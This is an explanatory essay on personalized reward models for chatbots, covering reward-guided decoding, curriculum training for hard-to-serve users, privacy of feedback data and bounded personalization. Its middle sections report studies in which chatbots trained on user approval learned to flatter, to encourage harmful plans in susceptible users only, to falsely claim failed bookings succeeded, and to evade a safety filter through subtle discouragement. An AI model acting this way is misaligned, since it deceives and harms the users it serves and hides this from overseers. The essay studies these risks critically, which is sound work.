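A more accurate personal reward model doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's answers suit the person better. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that retraining a chatbot for every user is too expensive, so developers will apply the reward model while the chatbot writes. At each step, the chatbot considers several possible next words. It combines each word's probability with the reward model's score for the text up to and including that word, then picks the word with the highest total.

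Rezk and colleagues tested personalized reward models on titles that researchers had given their own papers. The reward models learned to prefer a researcher's real title to the title of a similar paper by somebody else. A chatbot then wrote titles from the abstracts, and Rezk and colleagues measured how many words these shared with the real ones. With a chatbot of 7 billion parameters, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points led to nearly identical overlap scores (45.9 to 46.0). Showing the chatbot similar examples of the researcher's own titles gave a score of 48.9 without any reward model.

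Judging the output with the same reward model that guided it would have hidden this. By that measure, titles written with an ordinary pooled reward model beat unguided ones 99.9% of the time.

The test may understate what personalization can do. The pooled reward models picked the real title about 85% of the time, more often than any personalized model, which suggests the real title depended mainly on the abstract, not the author's taste. Word overlap is also a crude measure of whether someone would like a title.

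How a developer uses the score also matters. Rezk and colleagues' method needs scores for unfinished text, but reward models usually learn from complete answers. Barreto and colleagues instead had their model choose among up to 40 finished answers. It chose answers that suited scripted users better than a pooled model's choices did, and its advantage grew with the number of answers. Ma and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy on the new benchmark was only weakly related to the quality of the answers produced using those models, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37. These correlations were higher than those for earlier benchmarks, but they come from only six reward models.

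Putting examples in the prompt was the best method in Rezk et al.'s study but was close to useless in the other two. Rezk et al. asked a language model to imitate a person's writing, while Dong et al. and Barreto et al. asked it to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Imitation may be easier to learn from a few examples.

### Users whose rewards are hard to reach

Some users may be poorly served even when their reward models are accurate. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, simulated walking robots for scripted users who each wanted a particular speed, and in some tests a particular energy use or height as well. Every user's reward model predicted at least 90% of new choices correctly. But training starts from a robot that barely moves. If a user wants it to run fast, their reward model gives nearly the same low reward to all the robot's early attempts, so the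 rewards provide no useful signal for improvement.

On a scale from 0 to 1, users who wanted a speed of 5 had a satisfaction of 0.001. Training eight times as long made no difference. Kim and Choi's solution, CurriPO, uses other people's preferences as stepping stones:

1. It fits a reward model to each user.
2. Among the users whom some saved controller already serves passably, it picks the one who is served worst.
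3. It starts from the saved controller that suits this user best, trains it further on their reward model, and saves the result.
4. It scores all the saved controllers with everyone's reward models and repeats the process.
5. In the end, each user gets the saved controller that their own reward model scores highest.

In the simplest test, with 100 users, the method achieved an average satisfaction of 0.51 in 1.6 hours, compared with 0.35 in 22 hours when each user's controller was trained separately. Training on the same kinds of users in random order sharply reduced satisfaction for those who were hard to reach.

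Nobody has tested this on chatbots, but a similar problem is plausible. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a chatbot generates. If every answer it writes for Karl is sympathetic, even an accurate reward model has no blunt answer to reward. A chatbot that already suits someone with a milder preference for bluntness might be a better starting point for him.

### Rewarding one person's approval

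The main argument against personal calibration is that a person's approval can differ from what is good for them. Someone may approve of flattery, or of encouragement to do something they will regret. In the measurement model, such an answer raises the signal without raising the value. A more accurate model of the person's approval would make the chatbot better at winning approval with such answers.

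In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model, which played the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most users approved of sensible advice, but some approved only when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

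When 2% of the users were of the second kind, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it still advised everyone else properly. It relied on cues in the descriptions of the users. These typically portrayed the susceptible users as dependent or gullible, but the result held even when they didn't mention gullibility.

This kind of harm is hard to detect by averaging over users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were the same as before training. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in others. In a booking task, a chatbot trained without a filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. A chatbot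 trained with the filter didn't do this, but it tried to talk users out of booking.

The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to identify susceptible users, if such users exist and leave recognizable traces. It can't show how many real users are susceptible, because language models played all the users.

Pooling feedback can protect susceptible users if the model can't distinguish them from other users. Suppose that 2% of users give harmful encouragement a reward of +1 and everyone else gives it −1. The average is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96, so the chatbot avoids it. Here the majority's preferences protect the minority, the reverse of the student-aid example. A reward model given the user's identity would assign the encouragement +1 for exactly the people it harms. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators provide similar protection, because the chatbot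 usually has no information about who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators.

Defenders of personalization can reply that a shared model can flatter too. Williams and colleagues trained one chatbot for all their users, and the best-known case outside the laboratory involved GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

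Flattery comes from rewarding approval, which a developer can do with or without personal reward models, but personalization probably makes it worse in two ways. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to be stronger if each user has their own model, since it could adapt to that person more closely. Flattery that differs from user to user is also harder to notice. After the GPT-4o update, the model flattered so many people that they could compare their experiences in public, but a person can't do that if their chatbot has learned only their own weaknesses, because nobody else has had the same experience.

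The risk also depends on the kind of feedback. Learning from Mara's choices that she likes detail leaves little room for manipulation. Training a chatbot to maximize her approval of its advice about her marriage leaves much more, especially if she rates the advice long before she can know how it turned out.

### What the data reveal

Personal calibration requires a record of each user's feedback, or at least of the weights fitted to it, and even a short list of weights can be sensitive. A strongly positive weight for religious answers suggests that the user is religious, and other weights could suggest their politics or health. The weights might also reveal which users are easy to flatter, which would be valuable to anyone trying to sell them something.

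Bodily signals raise further problems because people can't easily control them. A user who declines to rate an answer about their illness may still reveal a reaction to it by sweating. Removing names doesn't make such recordings anonymous, since a model can identify people from their signals. Behavioral data such as mouse movements and response times are less intimate, but software can collect them without the user noticing.

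Annotators are less free than users to refuse to wear a sensor, because someone like Ruth may need the job. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from bodily or behavioral data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether the ban covers a system that estimates how much Ruth likes an answer probably depends on whether liking counts as an emotion.

The reward-feature design can reduce how much data a company holds. Barreto and colleagues need only an anonymous code for each rater, and they note that a user's weights can be fitted locally while the shared features come from a central system. A phone could then keep Mara's choices and send only her two weights. But the company would still see those weights if the chatbot runs on its servers, and it would have to rely on the phone's calculation without seeing the choices behind it.

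### Personal preferences within common bounds

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment...* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which national or international rules would set limits that nobody can change. Organizations that provide a chatbot could add their own limits, and users could personalize it within both. Karl could get blunt answers, but his feedback couldn't teach the chatbot to help him hurt someone.

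To implement such bounds, Barreto and colleagues suggest adding features to the reward model for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. The developer could give these features fixed weights that personal feedback can't alter, but strong personal preferences could still outweigh them. If safety is worth at most 5 points, for example, a harmful answer that scores 0 for safety and 6 for personal appeal beats a safe answer that scores 5 and 0. To prevent this, the developer can discard every answer below a minimum safety score and use the personal score only to choose among the rest.

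The minimum is only as reliable as the model that measures safety. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot passed its filter and still acted against the user, because the filter detected lies better than subtle discouragement. Bounds are therefore most reliable for harms visible in a single answer. Flattery is often not visible this way, since one compliment is harmless and the damage comes from hundreds. To catch it, a developer would have to examine what a chatbot tells the same person over weeks, which requires keeping more of the data that users may want deleted.

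Someone also has to decide which differences are matters of taste. Tone and length are easy cases. It is harder to decide whether a user who rejects vaccines should get answers that agree with them, or whether a chatbot should give a religious user religious advice about divorce. A rule that keeps facts the same for everyone would settle the vaccine question but not the divorce question, where the user's faith may be what makes one answer better for them.
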